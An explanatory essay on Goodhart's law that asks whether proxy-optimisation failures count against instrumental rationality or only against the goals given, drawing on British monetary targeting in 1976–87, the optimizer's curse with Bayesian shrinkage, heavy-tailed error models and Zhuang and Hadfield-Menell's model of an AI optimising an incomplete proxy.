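# Do Goodhart failures show a flaw in instrumental rationality, or only in the goals it is given?

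## Two readings of a Goodhart failure, and how to tell them apart

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once someone uses it as a target. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". He meant it half as a joke. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted, he calls it a throwaway line based on only limited observation. Other writers took it more seriously, and in 1997 Marilyn Strathern reworded it more briefly: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

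A Goodhart failure occurs when optimising a measure makes it stop tracking what it was meant to represent, so that further gains on the measure are useless or harmful. A school that drills its pupils for an exam can raise its marks while the pupils learn less. The marks are the proxy, and learning is the intended goal. AI designers face the same problem when they train a system to increase a numerical reward that only stands in for what they want. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, point out that the importance of these effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, which is why they think the problem is especially pressing in AI.

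People who look at such a failure tend to reach one of two diagnoses. The first blames rational optimisation. On this view, the exam was a fair guide to learning until people put more effort into raising marks, even though its questions stayed the same. Nobody can write down everything they want from a school, so a method that maximises a written goal will eventually do so at the expense of something the goal leaves out. Optimisation is therefore a poor method, because it works only with perfect instructions, which people never have.

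Others blame only the objective. If the rewards had followed learning, the same effort and ingenuity would have gone into teaching. They also argue that anyone who calls the outcome a failure is judging that another course would have served the intended goal better. Such a critic already assumes that people ought to choose means that serve their ends, so the criticism can hardly count against instrumental rationality.

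The logical point is sound, but how much it proves depends on what "instrumental rationality" means, and the two camps often use the phrase differently.

### Three things called instrumental rationality

In its oldest and most minimal sense, instrumental rationality means taking suitable means to one's ends, given one's beliefs. A person who wants to stay dry, believes it will rain and takes an umbrella is rational in this sense. The definition leaves open which ends people should have and whether they can also reason about those ends.

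Decision theorists usually define rationality more exactly, as having preferences that satisfy the axioms of expected utility. The preferences must rank every pair of options (completeness), and someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C (transitivity). If someone prefers A to B, mixing each with the same chance of C must not reverse the preference (independence). If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B (continuity). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility, for some assignment of utilities. The theorem doesn't require anyone to calculate this sum, and it doesn't restrict what the preferences are about. An agent that cares only about recorded exam marks, and ranks every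 gamble accordingly, breaks none of the axioms.

The phrase also covers a search, by a person or a machine, for whatever scores highest on an explicitly written function. Critics who blame optimisation usually mean this kind of search.

The three can easily occur separately. People who get home by habit take a suitable means to their end without maximising any written function. A program that selects news stories to maximise clicks computes its maximum correctly, though it may have no ends at all. The publisher who installed it in order to have better-informed readers has chosen a bad means to his end. If he could have foreseen the failure, it is a lapse in his means-end reasoning.

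Expected utility can be a standard for judging choices or a procedure for making them. By the standard, a choice is good if no available alternative had higher expected utility. But this standard may favour a procedure that looks nothing like maximising. Suppose a manager can either follow whichever plan her model scores highest or keep to a familiar plan with a utility of 6. Nine times in ten, the model is sound and its top plan has a utility of 10. One time in ten, the model omits something important and the plan has a utility of −50. Following the model has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so by the standard she should keep to the familiar plan rather than choose the one with the highest modelled value.

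Defenders of explicit maximisation can reply that she was maximising the wrong quantity, and that the calculation will favour the familiar plan once she includes the one-in-ten chance. That is correct whenever someone knows the chance. In a typical Goodhart failure nobody does, because whoever built the model overlooked the gap between proxy and goal. Estimating unknown errors takes another model, which can also have errors. In many arguments about whether Goodhart failures discredit rationality, one side defends the standard while the other criticises the procedure, and both can be right.

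### The goal test and the procedure test

Two thought experiments help locate the fault in a particular case. A failure passes the goal test if it would disappear were the system given the intended goal instead of the proxy, with everything else unchanged. It passes the procedure test if it would disappear were the system to optimise the same proxy differently, or to a different degree.

Both tests can give uninformative results. An optimiser with true beliefs and unlimited powers of search will, if it maximises the intended goal, achieve as much of that goal as anyone could, so its failures all pass the goal test by definition. The goal test is informative when the failure persists after the swap, because a false belief, a noisy estimate or some other defect must then be contributing. The procedure test can be uninformative because stopping optimisation altogether prevents any improvement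 as well as any Goodhart failure. The result counts against the procedure only if a gentler or different method achieves more of the intended goal than the original hard optimisation did.

The procedure test is also easier to carry out than the goal test. An institution can often run it by lowering the stakes or capping the effort and watching what happens. The goal test is mostly a thought experiment, because people use a proxy when they cannot measure or write down what they want.

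A failure can pass both tests. The drilling would stop if the authorities could reward teachers for what pupils learn. It would also stop if they kept the exam but attached no reward to the marks. The imperfect measure and the pressure on it were both necessary for the failure, so neither is the sole cause. The authorities can still ask which of the two they are able to change, and what they would lose by changing it.

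### British monetary control

Goodhart's own case is harder to classify than the school case. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, described running it as "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks in several countries were also turning to money supply targets in those years. They cared about inflation, believed that it moved with the money supply, and hoped that they could control the money supply. Each tended to pick the monetary aggregate whose past relation to national income in cash terms looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and according to *Goodhart's law* the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates that the authorities had chosen.

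Britain chose broad money, meaning notes, coin and UK residents' bank deposits. Officials called it M3, or £M3 when they counted only sterling deposits. The important measure was its velocity, which is national income in cash terms divided by the stock of money. If velocity is steady, money growth of 10% goes with income growth of 10%, and slowing one slows the other. If velocity falls by 4% a year, the same money growth goes with income growth of less than 6%. A ministerial answer in Hansard (1988), the record of proceedings in Parliament, gives the velocity of M3 year by year. From 1963 to 1971 it stayed between 2.94 and 3.23. It then dropped to 2.56 in 1974, rose to 3.67 in 1980 and fell back to 2.64 in 1986.

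The government began publishing monetary targets in 1976, after the first of these swings. Hotson, an economist who worked at the Bank from 1978, traces their development in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (2010). Denis Healey, the Labour Chancellor, announced a 12% target for M3 in July 1976, during a crisis of confidence in sterling, and a range of 9–13% for £M3 that December. The Conservative government that took office in 1979 kept £M3 as the measure and tightened the targets. Its Medium-Term Financial Strategy of March 1980 set a range of 7–11%, which would fall by a point a year to 4–8% in 1983–84.

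The outturns did not follow the targets. In the table, the amounts for the first two years are sums of quarterly figures in Hansard (1979), the 1980–81 entry follows Hotson, and the growth rate for the last year comes from Hansard (1987).

| Target year | Target range for broad money | Outturn |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–77 | 9–13% | Rose by £2.8 billion; the top of the range allowed £4.9 billion |
| 1977–78 | 9–13% | Rose by £6.3 billion; the top of the range allowed £5.2 billion |
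| 1980–81 | 7–11% | Large overshoot |
| 1986–87 | 11–15% | Rose by 19% |

Ministers changed the target ranges over time. The 1981 Budget kept to the planned reduction, with a range of 6–10% (Hansard, 1981). A year later the Chancellor raised the range to 8–12% and told the Commons that this implied no relaxation of purpose (Hansard, 1982). By 1986 the range was 11–15%, which the Chancellor justified by "the experience of the past six years" (Hansard, *Monetary policy*). From May 1979 to March 1986, £M3 grew by 123% (Hansard, 1986), or roughly 12% a year.

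Inflation still fell, from 17% in 1979–80 to 4% in 1984–85, according to a Treasury paper in the archive of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. The authorities kept missing their targets for the measure but got much of the result they wanted from it. The link between the measure and the goal failed, though not as it did in the drilled school, where the score rose while the goal suffered.

Control was only one of several things that broke that link. Goodhart accepted that the oil shock, the property boom and bust, and sharply varying interest rates would have weakened the relation anyway. After the government abolished exchange controls in October 1979, banks could avoid direct limits on their lending by routing it offshore, which made those limits useless. Deregulation in the early 1980s brought business back onto the banks' books, and banks moved into mortgages. Hotson reports that higher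 interest rates, the main remaining tool, did little to reduce borrowing in the short run and might even increase the need for it.

The goal test replaces £M3 with lower inflation, but lower inflation was already the goal. In a 1986 lecture, printed as the Bank of England's *Financial change and broad money*, the Governor called the money targets an intermediate objective. The fundamental aim was to squeeze out inflation, and the authorities had chosen the targets because they believed that broad money and incomes had a reasonably stable relation. A Chancellor who wanted low inflation and held that belief would still have steered by £M3. The fault therefore lies in the belief about means, rather than in the goal or the instrumental reasoning. The Governor came close to this diagnosis in a 1987 speech, the Bank of England's *The instruments of monetary policy*. He reported progress towards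 the ultimate objective but less success with the intermediate aims, because the relation had proved less reliable than the Bank had hoped.

Means-end rationality is relative to what the agent believes, so acting on a false belief need not be irrational, though the belief itself may be unreasonable. Two of the Bank of England's own economists had reported in an internal note of 1977 that they could find no simple equation for the demand for M3. Hotson, who quotes the note, thinks this misses the purpose of the targets, which he says never rested on an econometric model. In his account, they were a device for restraining government borrowing, and Goodhart favoured them partly because politicians nearly always wanted to put off raising interest rates. If that was the goal, an unstable velocity did less damage to it, but still did some. The Bank's *Setting monetary objectives* concedes that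 the assurance given by an earlier target for credit depended on a workable degree of stability between money and income.

The procedure test gives a split result. Until 1979 the authorities treated an overshoot as a signal that they had to act or give a credible explanation, and they tolerated the one in 1977–78. *The long road to 1981*, a chapter on British money targets, goes further, describing the authorities as very reluctant to take such targets seriously in the decade after 1968. From 1979 the new government pursued the targets much harder. It raised the Bank's lending rate to a record 17% and aimed at money growth of 7–11% when retail prices were rising at close to 20% a year. A deep loss of international competitiveness and a recession followed, though North Sea oil was also pushing sterling up. In July 1980 the authorities cut interest rates while £M3 was still far above its range.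 Gordon Richardson, the Governor at the time, compared the measure to a garden thermometer that one concludes is broken because it shows warmth when there is frost on the trees.

Looser handling thus limited the harm from following £M3, but it did not repair £M3 as a measure. Its velocity kept falling for years after the government gave up strict targeting. If the failure is the recession, it may pass the procedure test, but the collapse of the statistical relation does not, at least for the 1980s. The decision of July 1980 is also evidence against the idea that rational agents must follow a proxy whatever the results, because the officials dropped the explicit target by reasoning about means to an end.

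### Four variants and what each puts in question

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart effects into four variants. In their basic set-up, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M. The regulator permits only states of the world in which M reaches a threshold c, and raising c increases the optimization pressure.

The regressional variant requires only noise. Let M = G + ε, where ε is a random error. States with a very high M tend to have both a high G and a large error, so G will predictably fall short of M. The student with the top mark in a large exam is probably good, but was probably also lucky on the day. Selecting on M still raises G on average. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect "cannot be avoided" with an inexact metric, but a chooser who expects it can adjust high readings downward. The failure therefore calls into question the habit of taking the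 estimate at face value. Central banks that picked the aggregate with the most stable record risked some disappointment of this kind even before they tried to control it. But regression alone would only have brought the chosen aggregates back towards the rest, and Goodhart observed that they did worse than that.

In the extremal variant, strong selection moves the world into a region where the old relation no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low when the wind is faster than it was designed for. A simplified model can fail in the same way. Suppose the true benefit of x units of something is x − x²/100. For x between 0 and 5 the benefit is almost equal to x, so an observer who has seen only that range will conclude that more is always better. But the benefit peaks at x = 50 and falls back to zero at x = 100. The belief about the relation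 is wrong and the pressure carries the chooser to where the error matters, so a failure of this type generally passes both tests. In 1981 Nigel Lawson, then a Treasury minister, explained the British overshoot in similar terms, saying that broad money had grown unusually fast while interest rates were high and inflation was falling. He expected the effect to be temporary, but it lasted well into his time as Chancellor.

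The causal variant arises from the regulator's own intervention. A teacher who alters the marks in the register changes the metric but not what the pupils have learned. The British authorities came close to this with "over-funding", selling more government bonds than the deficit required in order to hold £M3 down. When Lawson ended the practice in 1985, £M3 began to overshoot its target. The component in question here is the agent's understanding of cause and effect. A regulator who knows only that M and G have moved together does not know how forcing M will affect G. Optimising more cautiously limits the damage but does not supply that knowledge. If the regulator knows that the intervention moves only the metric, its incentives explain the failure. *Goodhart's law* mentions that authorities with a published target often want to show that they have met it.

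Finally, the adversarial variant involves other agents with goals of their own. The standard example is a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India that led people to breed cobras, though Manheim and Garrabrant treat the story as historically doubtful. In Britain, critics alleged that over-funding let company treasurers "round-trip", borrowing by issuing bills and placing the money elsewhere at a profit. In the cobra story, the officials did little optimising beyond setting a price, while the breeders chose effective means to their own ends. A bounty for a fall in the number of wild cobras would have removed the reason to breed them, as would a bounty lower than the cost of rearing a snake. The failure passes both tests, although only the officials reasoned badly, by not considering how other people would respond to the price.

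## Choosing the best of many honest estimates

The regressional variant is the hardest of the four to blame on the goal. It can arise even when a person knows exactly what she wants and has an honest estimate of how much of it each option would bring. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that someone who always takes the option with the highest estimate should still expect to be disappointed on average. They wrote for decision analysts, who rank options by estimated expected value or utility and recommend the highest.

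In their set-up, each option has a true value, which is what an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would produce. Nobody can afford that analysis, so the decision maker relies on estimates. She might pay consultants $50,000 for them when finding the true values would cost millions. The estimates contain errors but no bias, so over many repetitions the estimates of any one option would average its true value. If she picked an option at random, she would on average get the value its estimate had led her to expect.

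### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose ten options each have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is 0 on average, but the decision maker acts on the highest of the ten. The highest estimate is below 0 only once in 1,024 times, and it is above 1 about 82% of the time.

To find the average, let F(v) be the probability that a single estimate is no higher than v. The highest estimate is no higher than v only if all ten are, which has probability F(v)¹⁰. The density of the highest estimate is therefore 10 × F(v)⁹ × f(v), where f is the normal density, and its mean is about 1.54. The winning option is worth 0 like the rest, so the average disappointment is also about 1.54. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for smaller numbers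 of options, which rise by less with each added option, from 0.56 for two to 0.85 for three and 1.03 for four.

Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that doesn't assume normal errors. The winner's overestimate is its estimate minus its true value. This is at least as large as the winner's estimate minus the best option's true value, because no option is worth more than the best one. That difference is at least as large as the best option's estimate minus its true value, because no estimate is higher than the winner's. The best option's estimate is unbiased, so this last difference averages zero. The winner's overestimate therefore averages zero or more.

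The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with equally spaced true values and errors that again have a standard deviation of 1. Their original paper understated the disappointment because of a simulation error, so the table uses the figures from their 2007 correction.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Average disappointment |
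|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

Errors that the options share do less damage. Suppose two options have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker will then pick an overestimated option. But two plans for developing an oil field may rest on the same guess about how much oil it holds. If that guess is the only source of error, both estimates are too high or both are too low, equally often, and the average disappointment is zero.

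### When an overestimate leads to a bad decision

An inflated estimate does not necessarily lead to a bad choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that the "curse" is the optimistic valuation. In the example with ten worthless options, the decision maker loses nothing by choosing the one with the highest estimate, because the other nine are worth no more. With three options of different value, the option with the highest estimate is usually the right one to pick.

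The overestimate leads to losses when she compares the winner with something other than the ten options. Suppose that any of the ten would cost 1 to carry out. At least one estimate exceeds 1 about 82% of the time, so she will usually go ahead and lose 1. The blog post describes a similar problem with decision trees, in which a person must value today a set of choices that she will make later. If she assumes that she will take the better branch each time, and values it at its raw estimate, she will overvalue the whole tree and may give up too much to enter it. Bidders for a contract can make the same mistake, which economists call the winner's curse, since the firm with the lowest estimate of its costs has probably underestimated them.

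Choosing well is therefore a separate task from knowing the value of what one has chosen. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, shows that the best statistical correction depends on which task the decision maker cares about. A company can tolerate an inflated estimate of a product's benefit if it only wants to pick the best version, but not if it must justify the cost of launching it.

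### The Bayesian correction

An overestimate can also change which option is chosen, if some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose option A has an estimated value of 3, with an error of standard deviation 2, and option B has an estimated value of 1.5, with an error of standard deviation 0.5. By the raw estimates, A is twice as good. But suppose experience with similar options shows that their true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, called the prior. Under this prior, only about one option in 740 is worth 3 or more, so an estimate of 3 with such a large error is probably due in large part to luck.

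Bayes' rule combines the two pieces of information. Let x be the true value, v the estimate, s the standard deviation of the error and τ the standard deviation of the prior. Given v, the probability density of x is proportional to

exp(−x²/2τ²) × exp(−(v − x)²/2s²).

The first factor favours values near the prior mean of 0, and the second favours values near the estimate. The product is another normal curve. It peaks where the slope of the combined exponent is zero, which requires x/τ² = (v − x)/s². Solving for x gives the corrected estimate:

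x = v × τ²/(τ² + s²).

The shrinkage factor, τ²/(τ² + s²), is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a very noisy one. For A it is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so the estimate of 3 shrinks to 0.6. For B it is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so 1.5 shrinks to 1.2. The decision maker should now choose B, which has about a 73% chance of being better than A.

If the prior mean is not zero, the same factor applies to the estimate's distance from that mean. *SAGE* (2026) applies this version of the formula to a method that repeatedly rewrites a language model's instructions and keeps rewrites that score well. The paper treats the uncorrected total gain of 29.4% as too optimistic and shrinks the gain from each round.

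When all the options have the same prior and their errors are the same size, the correction does not change the ranking, because it multiplies every estimate by the same positive fraction. If A and B both had errors of standard deviation 2, their estimates would shrink to 0.6 and 0.3, and A would stay ahead. The correction would then matter only for deciding whether A was worth its cost. If options like B have usually turned out better than options like A, their priors differ, and the order can change even with equal errors.

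Shrinkage removes the average disappointment because each corrected estimate is the average true value of all the options that would produce the same raw estimate. The decision maker chooses by looking at the estimates, which the correction already takes into account, so choosing adds no new bias. Suppose she draws ten options from the prior above and estimates each with an error of standard deviation 1. The highest raw estimate averages 2.18, but the true value of that option averages 1.09. The correction halves every estimate, so her expectation for the chosen option also averages 1.09. Choosing the highest estimate is still better than picking an option at random, which would average 0.

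### The fault lies in a crude procedure

Changing the goal would not prevent this failure. The decision maker already wanted the option with the highest true value, and each estimate was an estimate of true value. Giving her the true values would end the disappointment, but it would change what she knows, not her goal. The procedure test gives a clearer result. If she uses the same estimates in a better way, the disappointment disappears, and in the case of A and B her expected gain doubles from 0.6 to 1.2.

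The failure therefore counts against one procedure, ranking options by their raw estimates and taking the highest. It doesn't count against expected utility maximisation, on which she should use everything she knows, including how noisy the estimates are and how good such options usually turn out to be. For option A, that calculation gives 0.6. Someone who uses 3 instead is reasoning as if the prior were infinitely wide, so that a true value of three million was as plausible beforehand as a value of 3. Hardly anyone believes that about real options. Smith and Winkler advise treating the results of an analysis "like the noisy estimates that they are" and combining them with prior estimates, which applies expected utility theory more fully than ranking by raw estimates does.

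### What happens if the prior is wrong

This defence of rational choice assumes that the decision maker has a suitable prior. Ben-Haim describes the Bayesian solution and then asks, "where do you get these pdf's?", meaning the probability distributions it relies on.

In the example, the choice between A and B depends on how widely she thinks true values vary. She will choose B if she puts their standard deviation below about 1.87, and A if she puts it higher. Suppose she believes it is 3 when it is really 1. She will correct A's estimate to 2.08 and B's to 1.46, choose A, and receive 0.6 on average. That is 1.48 less than she expected and half of what B would have given her on average, even though she followed the Bayesian procedure correctly. She can't detect her mistake about the standard deviation from the two estimates alone.

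An organisation with a long record of similar decisions can estimate the prior from that record. If the true values have variance τ² and the errors have variance s², then raw estimates have variance τ² + s². An organisation that knows the size of its errors can therefore subtract s² from the variance of its past estimates to find τ². Statisticians call this empirical Bayes, and it suits internet companies, which run large numbers of randomised trials on their products. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian results are sensitive to the prior, and arguably more so when an organisation looks only at its winners. Their method, developed at Meta, adjusts the shrinkage to each experiment to reduce that sensitivity. In a later version of the paper, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that it gave less biased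 estimates than existing methods, even when some of its assumptions were substantially wrong. These are a company's tests of its own method, but they suggest that a poor prior does limited harm when there is plenty of data to correct it, which a central bank choosing a monetary target does not have.

Fresh data can also correct the winner's estimate without any prior. A second, independent measurement of the chosen option has no tendency to be too high, because the option was not selected for doing well on it. Evaluating an option with the same model used to choose it removes this protection. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which every policy has a true value of zero, but the model used to select a policy predicts a gain from it. However, a second measurement of the winner does not show whether a rejected option was better.

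Ben-Haim prefers a method that needs no probabilities. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable value, then picks the option whose estimate could be too high by the largest multiple of its typical error without the result falling below that minimum. If she needs at least 0.5, A's estimate can be off by (3 − 0.5)/2 = 1.25 times its typical error and B's by (1.5 − 0.5)/0.5 = 2 times, so she picks B. If she needs at least 1.2, the multiples are 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, so she picks A. The method avoids the prior, but the choice depends on the minimum she sets and how accurately she has judged the typical errors.

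### When a few errors are very large

The shrinkage formula also assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose instead that 99 estimates in 100 have an error of standard deviation 0.5, as B's did, and the other is a blunder, such as a misplaced decimal point, with an error of standard deviation 10. The prior is unchanged. The table shows the average true value of an option with a given estimate, first without blunders and then with them.

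| Estimate | Average true value without blunders | Average true value with one blunder in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 0.06 |

An estimate of 6 is almost certainly a blunder, so it contains hardly any information about the option. A decision maker who knows about the blunders will prefer an option estimated at 1.5, while one who relies on the normal formula will choose the option estimated at 6 and expect 4.8 from it. All the estimates come from the same process and have the same chance of error, yet the highest is no longer the best choice. The rule that equal errors preserve the ranking holds for normal errors but not for errors in general.

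In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study this problem mathematically. As in the regressional variant, the measure M is the goal G plus an error, which they call the discrepancy ξ. In most of their results, ξ is independent of G. The effect of stricter selection on G then depends on the tails of the distributions of G and ξ, that is, on how quickly values become rarer as they become more extreme. They call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it is harmful.

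Normal distributions have light tails, and strict selection on them is harmless. If G has a standard deviation of 1 and ξ has a standard deviation of ε, the average goal among the selected candidates is close to m/(1 + ε²), where m is the lowest measure that qualifies and 1/(1 + ε²) is the shrinkage factor. This average keeps rising in proportion to m. The correlation between M and G within the selected group does fall towards zero, but very slowly, and partly because the selected candidates all have nearly the same M.

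A somewhat heavier tail makes further selection useless. Suppose G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ξ follows an exponential distribution with mean 0.1. To pass a threshold of m, a candidate with G = 1 needs an error of at least m − 1, while one with G = 0 needs an error of at least m. For any m above 1, the candidate with G = 1 is about 22,000 times as likely to pass. Raising m further removes good and bad candidates in equal proportion, so the average G among those left stays at about 0.9.

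With a power law, the tail is heavier still, and strict selection becomes harmful because it loses the benefit of milder selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the probability of an error larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x²·⁵. At a threshold of 2, the candidate with G = 1 is 5.7 times as likely to pass as the one with G = 0. At a threshold of 10 it is only 1.3 times as likely, and at 100 the two have almost the same chance. As selection gets stricter, the average G of the candidates that pass first rises and then falls back towards 0.5, the average under random choice. It can't fall below 0.5 while errors are independent of the goal, because a better candidate always has at least as good a chance of passing.

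When the goal has a heavy tail too, M becomes an excellent guide to G at the highest values of M if extremely good candidates are more common than extremely large errors. If the errors are more common, the relation between M and G eventually turns negative. In one example where the goal and the errors both follow power laws, the harm appears only when the selector keeps about one candidate in four million, so it would not have shown up in tests with milder selection.

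### Errors that depend on the goal

The outcome can be much worse if the errors depend on the candidate's quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same standard deviation at every level of the goal, so by the usual checks the estimates are honest and equally precise. But the worse a candidate is, the heavier the tail of its error. As selection becomes stricter, a growing share of the selected candidates comes from the worst of the population, and the average value of the goal among those selected falls without limit. The normal shrinkage formula would not help, because it shrinks every estimate by the same factor and so keeps them in the same order.

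Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that this danger does not arise with every kind of dependence. If the goal and the error are jointly normal, and the goal varies more than the error, the average goal keeps rising under selection however closely the two are related. But in their example with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when the goal is low, the average goal falls to zero, its lowest possible value. A lighter tail speeds up the fall in that example, because only the very worst candidates can still produce an error large enough to pass. Predicting the effect of selection therefore requires knowing how errors relate to the goal as well as how heavy their tail is.

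A Bayesian with accurate beliefs about both could allow for them, as the decision maker who knew about blunders did. But such beliefs are hard to form, because very large errors are rare and a record of ordinary cases may contain none. A decision maker who doesn't know how likely such errors are has a reason to distrust the highest estimates, and she would miss it if she relied on a normal model. In the power-law example, she would do better to select less strictly.

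El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate how a plausible measure can fail in this way. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever he has already seen. The measure and the goal use the same formula for the user's satisfaction, but the measure underestimates how strongly past content shapes his tastes. Across 100,000 randomly drawn settings of the algorithm, the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8. The best setting scores 56,539 on the goal, while the setting that scores highest on the measure scores 986 on the goal. They do not regard so simple a model as compelling evidence about real systems, but they conclude that a correlation between measure and goal is not a strong argument that maximising the measure is safe.

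## A goal that leaves out part of what matters

The optimizer's curse comes from noisy estimates, and a decision maker can suffer it while pursuing exactly what she wants. A goal that leaves out something important can fail even without noise. In the Greek story, King Midas wishes that everything he touches will turn to gold. He gets his wish and starves because his food turns to gold too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, begin with this story and then build a mathematical model of incomplete goals.

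### The model

In this model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that a person cares about. True utility, u, rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same. A cost function, c, also rises with every feature. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if c(s) ≤ 0, and raising one feature can require lowering another. No feature k can fall below its lower bound, bₖ.

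The person cannot change the world herself, so she must work through a machine. She gives it a proxy utility function that depends on only some of the features, because she cannot list or measure the rest. The machine then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows. The model contains no uncertainty, so the machine is never wrong about the effects of its actions.

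Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can total at most 100. Revenue and engagement quality are easier to measure than well-being, so the proxy includes only those two.

Suppose that no feature can fall below 0, and that revenue and quality start at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16. The best feasible state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. The machine raises revenue and quality, first by using up spare resources and then by taking equally from the other two features. True utility climbs to 20 when all four features reach 5. But the proxy is 10 at that point and can still rise, so the machine keeps going. It stops with revenue and quality at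 about 7.07 each and the other two at 0, which leaves true utility at 14.1, lower than at the start.

### Why the omitted features fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles in some state, every feature that the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. Suppose an omitted feature were still above its lower bound. The machine could lower that feature slightly, which would free some resources without changing the proxy. It could then use those resources to slightly increase a feature that the proxy does include, which would raise the proxy. The machine would therefore not have settled in that state.

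The philosopher Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this proof assumes the proxy rises with every feature it includes, but assumes nothing about true utility. The proof therefore also applies to a proxy that people choose only because it has correlated with what they want. If only x matters and the machine maximises y, x ends at its minimum, however closely the two were correlated in the past.

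The proof depends on the assumption that cutting an omitted feature always frees something the machine can use. This is often true when features compete for money, time or space on a screen, but it is not true of every feature. A school that ruined its pupils' health would not get the best exam marks, so even a school that cared only about marks would keep its pupils fairly healthy, though perhaps less healthy than their parents would like.

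The theorem also does not show that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that it "may not even be suboptimal". Neth gives an example in which x and y can total at most 5 and true utility is x + 2y. If neither can fall below 0, a machine that maximises y alone ends with x = 0 and y = 5. This state also maximises true utility, because a unit of y counts the same towards the limit as a unit of x but adds twice as much utility.

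### An example with two features

In Neth's main example, x might be happiness and y beauty. True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and a state is feasible if

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of a feature therefore uses twice as much of the budget as the unit before it. True utility is highest when the budget is split equally between the two features. Then 2ˣ = 10, so x and y are both about 3.32 and true utility is about 6.64. Suppose beauty is too hard to measure and the machine maximises x alone. It pushes y to 0, which leaves 2ˣ = 19, so x and true utility are both about 4.25.

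The theorem does not describe how the machine reaches that state. The table assumes the machine starts from (3, 3) and takes nothing from y until it has used up the spare budget. The last column gives how much y the machine must give up at that point for each further unit of x.

| x (the proxy) | y | True utility | Price of x in units of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
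| 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 | 9 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 19 |

The machine can raise x by 1 before true utility falls back to its starting level. Raising x by the last 0.25 then lowers true utility by 1.75. Most of the harm comes from a small final gain in the proxy, which the machine pursues only because it has no reason to stop.

This failure passes both the goal test and the procedure test. If the machine maximised x + y, it would reach 6.64. If it kept the proxy x but stopped at 3.58, it would reach 6.58, which is nearly as good.

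The starting point also matters. From (2, 2), where true utility is 4, the machine can raise x to 4 without changing y, which raises true utility to 6. True utility then falls to 4.25, which is still slightly higher than at the start. Someone who could choose only between this machine and no machine should use it.

### When maximising the proxy does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under a certain condition, a machine given an incomplete goal will reduce true utility to or below any given level, however low, if the lower bound of an omitted feature is low enough. The result holds for every proxy only if this condition, which Neth calls Compactness, is met. Compactness requires that for any utility level v, the set of states with u(s) ≥ v and c(s) ≤ 0, ignoring the features' lower bounds, is closed and bounded. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that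 either violates the constraint c(s) ≤ 0 or is worse than v.

Compactness tends to hold when each extra unit of a feature adds less value or takes more resources to produce. Neth's main example satisfies it, because x can never exceed 4.32 but y could in principle fall without limit. If y could fall to −1 instead of stopping at 0, the machine would end with a true utility of 3.29 and would do harm even if it started from (2, 2). If y could fall to −100, true utility would end at about −96.

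Neth objects that Compactness is too weak to explain actual harm. The condition holds in his example, yet the machine still improves on (2, 2), because y cannot fall below 0. The theorem shows that optimisation would be terrible if the lower bounds were low enough, but they might not be.

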